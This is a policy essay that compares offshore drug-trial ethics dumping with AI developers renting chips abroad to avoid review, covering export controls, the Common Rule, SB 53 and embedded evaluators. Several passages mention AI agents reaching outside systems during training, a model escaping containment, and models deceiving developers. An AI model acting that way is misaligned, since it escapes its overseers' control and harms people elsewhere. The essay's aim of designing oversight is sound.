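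The gap stayed open for about three years. BIS now claims that the 2023 rule always covered renting, but it had advised companies that providing computing capacity did not count as an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A government that reviewed AI experiments might be just as slow to respond when developers began renting abroad. A training run takes only a few months, so it could finish before the government acted.

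### Would strict rules drive developers away?

In a 2025 submission to the American government, OpenAI warned of "regulatory arbitrage", which Abiri takes to mean that developers will go where there is least oversight. OpenAI told the British government that companies decide where to train models based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", and that talent will gather where training takes place.

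OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, and its British submission was about copyright, not safety. The prediction about talent is also doubtful, since Chinese developers could rent chips in Malaysia without moving their researchers there. But the claim that companies consider compliance when they choose a site is plausible, and Uber's move to Arizona is one example.

Anderljung and colleagues, who included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wanted governments to regulate frontier AI but thought regulation could backfire if companies moved to places with less demanding rules. They suggested regulating the models that people in a country can use, wherever the developer trained them. Few customers will move abroad to use a different model, and few companies will want to give up a large market. This is a good answer for commercial products, but it is much less helpful for an experiment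 that does harm before there is a product, or that never leads to one.

Abiri argues that governments can keep safety rules and stay competitive, and that oversight slows developers much less than they claim. His example is China, where the technology company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. But once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models got through the process within weeks. Chinese developers were also catching up with American ones during this period. On one popular ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

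The Chinese evidence shows that developers can make fast progress under compulsory review. It is weaker evidence on whether review drives developers abroad, because the review concerned public release. Baidu could hardly have avoided it by training its chatbot abroad and then offering it in China. Anderljung and colleagues recommended this kind of rule.

Much of Abiri's other evidence comes from different industries. After the FDA began charging companies fees in 1992 and adopted fixed deadlines, its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. In Britain, financial companies that joined a regulator's test scheme raised 15% more money. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be costly, citing an American banking law that added more than $50 billion a year to banks' expenses. These examples support the view that a well-staffed regulator can be quick, but they aren't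 evidence of what a company will do when a quick regulator rejects its plans.

Abiri argues that a country should not give up safety for a lead that may last only months. For an individual company, however, the narrow gap between competitors makes delay riskier. If its closest rival is four months behind, a six-month review could let the rival overtake it, so the company has more reason to run the experiment somewhere else.

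Threats to leave are also weak evidence that companies will move. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI still operates there. Abiri also cites a survey in which 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Many people who consider moving never do, and founders may want to go mainly because raising money is easier in America.

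There is some evidence that companies hold back products. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulation, but Britain had no law on frontier AI, so other rules, such as data protection, or ordinary business decisions must explain the British delays. A company can also delay a release in France without moving any research elsewhere.

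Both sides mostly discuss whether companies, investment and talent will leave a country. Abiri is probably right that a reasonable system of review would not cause a mass departure, since developers need customers, staff and investors, who are hard to replace. But moving one experiment is a much smaller decision. The developer in country A could keep its headquarters, researchers and customers, and rent chips abroad only for the run its reviewers had refused. The move would not show up in national figures on investment or employment.

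Developers' temptation to move an experiment would depend on how slow and strict the review was. If reviewers took two weeks and usually said yes, few developers would bother to move a large run, since they would have to find tens of thousands of chips and trust a foreign company with their most valuable secrets. Moving might well seem worth the effort after an outright refusal or a year's delay.

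### Who is at risk?

A badly reviewed drug trial mainly harms its participants. In Kano, the children most at risk were in the hospital where Pfizer ran its trial. A trial can also have wider effects, such as the later fall in vaccination in northern Nigeria, and a live vaccine may spread to people outside the trial. But one can usually locate the participants through the clinic.

Some AI experiments are similar. Penda Health tested AI Consult with patients at its own clinics in Nairobi, so a Kenyan ethics committee was a sensible body to review the study.

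A frontier AI experiment can harm people who live far from the data centre. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government website for health statistics during training. The incident became public in September, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. An agent could reach far more dangerous places than a statistics website, but the Australian government does not seem to have had any say in the training.

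An experiment can also affect other countries even if the model stays contained. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language. Smith mentions an estimate that 70% of websites use PHP. Everyone benefits if the people who repair software learn of such flaws first. But if a developer tested a model in a poorly protected data centre, thieves could steal the results and use them to attack websites in almost any country.

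The government of a host country may have too little reason to refuse a dangerous training run. Suppose a country would earn $10 million in taxes and fees from hosting one. There is a 5% chance that the model will escape and cause $1 billion of damage around the world, so the expected damage is $50 million. If 1% of the damage would fall on the host country, its own expected loss is only $500,000. Its officials could fully understand the danger and still approve the run, because other countries would bear almost all of the risk. In a drug trial, most of the people at risk live in the host country, so its government has a stronger reason to be careful, even if it sometimes fails to protect them.

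The host country's consent is therefore a weaker safeguard than it is in medicine. Guinea-Bissau could protect its babies from a trial it considered unethical by refusing to host it, but refusing to host OpenAI's training would not have protected Australia's website. Nor would another host country's approval have meant that Australians consented. As with Uber's road tests, the people at risk would have no chance to refuse, so a reviewer of AI experiments would have to consider the interests of people in other countries.

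## Which rules could follow a developer abroad?

A country can regulate AI experiments within its borders, and it can also make rules that apply to its companies, money or technology abroad. If country A refuses to let a developer based there run an experiment, the developer might rent chips in country B and run it there instead. The experiment would be outside a law that covers only data centres in country A, but not outside one that covers every developer based in country A. The government might struggle to enforce the second law, though.

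| What the rule is tied to | Example in medicine | Possible example in AI | How someone might escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Permission for a trial in the United States | A permit for training runs inside a country | Go abroad |
| Person or company | A medical board disciplines a doctor for misconduct abroad | Safety duties for every developer based in a country | Use a separate company abroad |
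| Money | Conditions on a research grant | Conditions on a research grant | Use private money |
| Market | Standards for foreign data in an application to sell a drug | Safety tests before a model goes on sale | Never sell the product there |
| Equipment | Export permits for dangerous germs | Export licences for chips | Buy equipment elsewhere |

### What American money requires of a foreign hospital

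About 20 federal agencies apply the Common Rule, the main American rules on research with people. It generally requires informed consent, independent ethics review and steps to minimise avoidable risks. It covers research that these agencies fund, wherever it takes place, according to *Moral Science* (2011), a report to President Obama by the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues. EU research grants also carry ethical conditions abroad, but the American system relies on a promise from each participating institution.

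Suppose a hospital in Uganda joins a malaria trial funded by the US National Institutes of Health. If its staff will treat participants or just obtain their consent, the hospital needs a Federalwide Assurance. This is a written promise to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of HHS, that it will follow the American rules. A senior official must sign the assurance, and the hospital must renew it every five years. The hospital must also use an ethics committee registered with OHRP. OHRP's *Terms of the Federalwide Assurance for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2025) add special protections for children, prisoners and pregnant women in research that HHS funds.

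Foreign institutions used to have more choice about which rules they promised to follow. The 2017 terms in OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects* let them choose the Common Rule or another standard, such as good clinical practice or India's national guidelines. But the choice made little difference to trials that HHS paid for, because HHS also required them to meet its own rules. For example, good clinical practice doesn't specifically limit when a committee may use a faster procedure to re-examine an ongoing trial, but a hospital that had chosen that standard still had to obey the American limits.

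The assurance gives the US government power over the hospital, since an institution without one can't use HHS money for this kind of research. But it is weak evidence that the hospital protects participants well, because a careless hospital could fill out the form as easily as a careful one. OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement* estimates that an institution needs 20 minutes to complete the new form, and 12,533 assurances were active in February 2025.

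### When are foreign protections "equivalent"?

The Common Rule allows an American agency to accept a foreign institution's procedures if they protect participants at least as well as the rule does. An older version of the provision, quoted in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects, Proposed Criteria for Determinations of Equivalent Protection* (2005), gave as an example guidelines consistent with the Declaration of Helsinki. The current wording, in the Social Security Administration's *To what does this policy apply?*, gives no example.

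HHS's *Report of the Equivalent Protections Working Group* (2003) proposed a way to decide. Officials would first work out what the American rules are meant to protect, then assess the foreign institution's procedures and compare the two. If the head of the agency approved the substitution, the institution would promise to follow its own procedures. The working group identified seven protections:

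1. The institution expects ethical conduct and careful review.
2. The ethics committee has enough authority and independence.
3. Its decisions are not biased or arbitrary.
4. Its reviews are thorough and of good quality.
5. Oversight is stricter when the risks are higher or participants are more vulnerable.
6. Participants do not face unnecessary or unjustified risks.
7. They take part voluntarily, after learning what they need to know.

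An institution would have to provide all seven, but could do so in its own way. For example, where people find it intimidating to sign an official document, an ethics committee might allow spoken consent. The working group would accept this if other procedures made sure that participants understood the study and were free to refuse.

The US Agency for International Development had a looser test. It judged the system as a whole and treated research that followed the standards of United Nations agencies as equivalent. That approach is quicker, but a good consent process could hide a weak committee. The working group's test avoids that problem but takes more work because somebody has to examine each institution.

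It is unclear whether anyone has ever used either test. Public Citizen wrote that the US Agency for International Development was the only agency known to have developed criteria, and that to its knowledge nobody had used them. Foreign hospitals therefore had to follow American procedures even where their own might have protected participants just as well.

### The gap for privately funded trials

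The Common Rule does not generally apply to a trial that a company or foundation pays for. The FDA has its own requirements if the sponsor wants to use the results to sell a drug in the United States. But a sponsor that uses private money, runs the trial entirely abroad and never submits the results to the FDA may face no American ethics review.

American institutions could partly close this gap by ticking a box on the assurance form that extended the Common Rule to all their research, regardless of who paid for it. OHRP could then investigate their privately funded studies too. OHRP proposed removing this option, and HHS reports that it updated the form in March 2026 to reduce paperwork and clarify which research its rules cover. A university can still apply the Common Rule to all its research as its own policy, but without OHRP's oversight. One commenter on the proposal warned that the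 change could also affect protections under state law, for instance in Virginia.

Conditions on public research money would leave the same gap in AI, because companies pay for most of the largest training runs themselves.

### The Guatemala experiments

American officials paid for and approved one of the worst known cases of unethical research abroad. Between 1946 and 1948, researchers from the US Public Health Service deliberately exposed 1,308 prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients in Guatemala to sexually transmitted infections (syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid) without their consent. The researchers recorded some form of treatment for only 678 of them, according to the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues' *Ethically Impossible* (2011).

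The researchers wanted to find better ways to prevent these diseases. John Cutler, a 31-year-old doctor, led the work in Guatemala under John Mahoney, who ran the Public Health Service's venereal disease laboratory in New York. At first they used infected sex workers to transmit the diseases. Later they also infected people directly, for example by putting bacteria on scratches in the skin. They injected syphilis into the fluid at the base of the skull of several women with epilepsy, one of whom lost the use of her legs for more than two months.

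The project had passed review at home. In February 1946 a panel of scientists and government doctors approved a proposal to infect "human volunteers". An advisory council then recommended the grant, worth $110,450, and Surgeon General Thomas Parran approved it. But Mahoney sat on the panel that assessed his own laboratory's project, and the people in the experiments were not volunteers.

The same group of doctors had behaved differently in the United States. In 1943 and 1944, Cutler and his colleagues tried to infect prisoners in Terre Haute, Indiana, with gonorrhoea. The plans included a consent form explaining the procedure and its risks. Joseph Moore, who helped plan the study, ruled out psychiatric patients because they could not give voluntary consent. He later chaired the panel that approved the Guatemala grant.

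The Presidential Commission thought the researchers probably chose the sites in Guatemala because they were out of public view and beyond the reach of American law. A colleague reported that Parran had told him, "You know, we couldn't do such an experiment in this country." The remark is second-hand, but it is close to an admission of what we now call ethics dumping. The researchers also had other reasons to choose Guatemala. Sex work was legal there, and Cutler credited the idea to Juan Funes, a Guatemalan doctor who had trained at Mahoney's laboratory.

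Guatemalan officials did not protect the participants either. Ministers signed agreements that gave the researchers access to prisons, barracks and hospitals, and senior army and hospital doctors helped with the work. The Americans had encouraged this cooperation by treating soldiers and supplying laboratory materials.

Secrecy also weakened oversight. In 1948 Mahoney advised against applying for a new grant because it would require a progress report. The experiments stayed largely unknown until the historian Susan Reverby found Cutler's papers at the University of Pittsburgh in 2003 and presented them in 2010. President Obama apologised to Guatemala that October.

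The case is good evidence that public money and approval at home offer little protection if the reviewers have an interest in the project and nobody independent checks what happens abroad. It is not evidence that the Common Rule fails today, because modern rules would clearly forbid these experiments.

Checking whether researchers follow the rules can still be difficult. For *Moral Science*, the Commission asked federal agencies about their research with people and found that they had supported more than 55,000 projects in fiscal year 2010. Many agencies could not readily say where the study sites were. The Commission concluded that the rules generally seemed to protect participants, but it could not say that every federally funded project protected them as well as possible.

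### Do state AI laws apply to training abroad?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its duties mainly on the developer. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The definition doesn't mention where the computers are. The strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

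A San Francisco company that trained such a model in Malaysia would therefore probably still be covered. Its researchers would start and monitor the run from California, so it would be hard to argue that everything had happened abroad. California's power over a foreign company with no staff or customers in the state would be much more doubtful, because courts limit how far a state can regulate conduct outside its borders.

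Unlike laws that apply only when a company releases a model, SB 53 also covers some models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it handles catastrophic risks from internal use. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

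However, SB 53 doesn't require a company to get permission for an experiment. The company writes its own framework and must then follow it, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. If the framework allows a risky training run, the law provides no reviewer who can refuse it, whether the chips are in California or abroad.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A model trained in Malaysia and offered to customers in Manhattan would meet this condition. A model that a California company trained abroad and used only in its San Francisco office might not, unless some of the developers worked in New York. Lawmakers later amended the act to bring it closer to SB 53.

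### Conditions on chips and cloud customers

Export controls can still apply to a chip after it leaves the country. The United States claims authority over many advanced chips made abroad, for example in Taiwan, because manufacturers use American technology to make them. It can attach conditions to a licence, and an operator who breaks them may be unable to get more chips.

In 2024 BIS, the American export control agency, created a scheme that lets approved foreign data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the centres must accept security requirements, reporting and on-site reviews. The scheme is meant to keep chips away from certain countries and military users, but a government could use similar conditions for safety. It could require data centres to confirm that a very large training run has passed an independent review before they rent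 out chips for it.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department, of which BIS is part, also proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The providers' foreign resellers would have had similar duties. Banks must likewise identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, even though they don't run their customers' businesses.

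The cloud proposal, like the BIS rule of November 2026, targeted foreign customers, so a safety rule would have to cover domestic developers too. If the government wanted to know about dangerous tests of finished models, the rule would also have to apply to smaller amounts of computing, and cloud companies might then have to report thousands of harmless customers.

Data centre operators can usually see who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. They often can't see what the model is learning, and customers have good reasons to keep this private. Chip rules therefore help regulators more with finding a large training run than with judging whether it is safe. The rules also become less useful if developers can get enough chips from China or another supplier outside American control.

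### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These pledges are voluntary, so their value depends on the access the companies actually give.

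An embedded evaluator could follow an AI experiment abroad more easily than a drug inspector can follow a clinical trial. If Anthropic rented chips in Norway, its researchers would probably still be in San Francisco, and an evaluator sitting beside them could read the same logs and test the same model without needing a visa or an interpreter.

But this works only if the evaluator can see all the company's important experiments. An agreement limited to models just before release would not cover a dangerous training run months earlier, and one limited to the company's own staff might not cover an experiment by a subsidiary or partner abroad. The evaluator would also need permission to warn a government or the public, because a confidential objection could leave the decision entirely to the company.

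### Forged approvals, closed sites and late discovery

In Kano, a backdated letter took the place of ethics review. California's law is open to a similar but less dishonest failure, because a company can publish an impressive framework and apply it poorly. A chip licence that required only a certificate would have the same problem if the data centre didn't check who issued the certificate. An evaluator with full access would be a better safeguard, since they could compare the approved plan with the experiment. They would still need to be independent, unlike Mahoney when his panel considered the Guatemala grant.

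The FDA already has trouble getting inspectors into some sites, particularly in China. State AI laws do little to solve the same problem for AI experiments, because California can't send officials into a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's agreement. Export licences could make access a condition of getting the chips, though American inspectors would still need the host country's cooperation. Embedded evaluators could do much of the inspection remotely, but a company might show them incomplete logs. They could check the logs against the data centre's bills. If the company reported a week-long test on 16 chips and the bill was for 32,000 chips over three months, the evaluators would know that something was missing.

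Preventing harm is harder than discovering it afterwards. California receives summaries every quarter, and a 90-day training run could begin and end between two of them. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it injures or kills someone, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not have met that definition.

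Cloud companies could report a large run as soon as a customer booked the chips, which would give a government time to ask questions. An evaluator could warn of danger during the run. Neither measure would prevent the harm unless someone had the authority to stop the experiment, and the companies' pledges do not give a government that authority.

### What a host country would need

Malaysia, Norway or Brazil could also review experiments in its own data centres. It would first need a law requiring developers to notify the government before a large or dangerous experiment and wait for an answer. The law would probably have to list small tests of dangerous abilities separately, since a threshold based on computing power would miss them.

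The reviewers would need to know what the developer planned to train, what earlier models had done, how the developer would contain the new one and who could switch it off. They would also need the expertise to judge the answers. A country might have excellent electrical engineers but hardly anyone who has tested whether an AI agent can escape its limits. It could charge the developer a fee to pay for some of this expertise. One per cent of the $140 million rent for the training run described earlier would be $1.4 million, enough to pay ten specialists $140,000 each for a year.

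Smaller countries could share reviewers. African regulators already do this for some medical trials through the African Vaccine Regulatory Forum, a network the World Health Organization set up in 2006. Regulators from several countries can examine an application together, and each country then makes its own decision. A group of countries in South-East Asia could do the same for AI experiments.

A host could also rely on a review in the developer's home country if it was good enough. HHS's seven protections would be a reasonable starting point, but the fifth and sixth would have to cover people outside the experiment, and the seventh would rarely help because most of those at risk would never have agreed to take part. The host should see the review and any objections, since it could learn very little from a certificate alone.

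The reviewers should not answer to the ministry that is trying to attract data centres. They would need the power to order an operator to disconnect a model or cut its access to chips, and a secure way to handle the developer's secrets. They would also need a way to contact other governments directly, because the first computers an escaped agent reached might be in another country.
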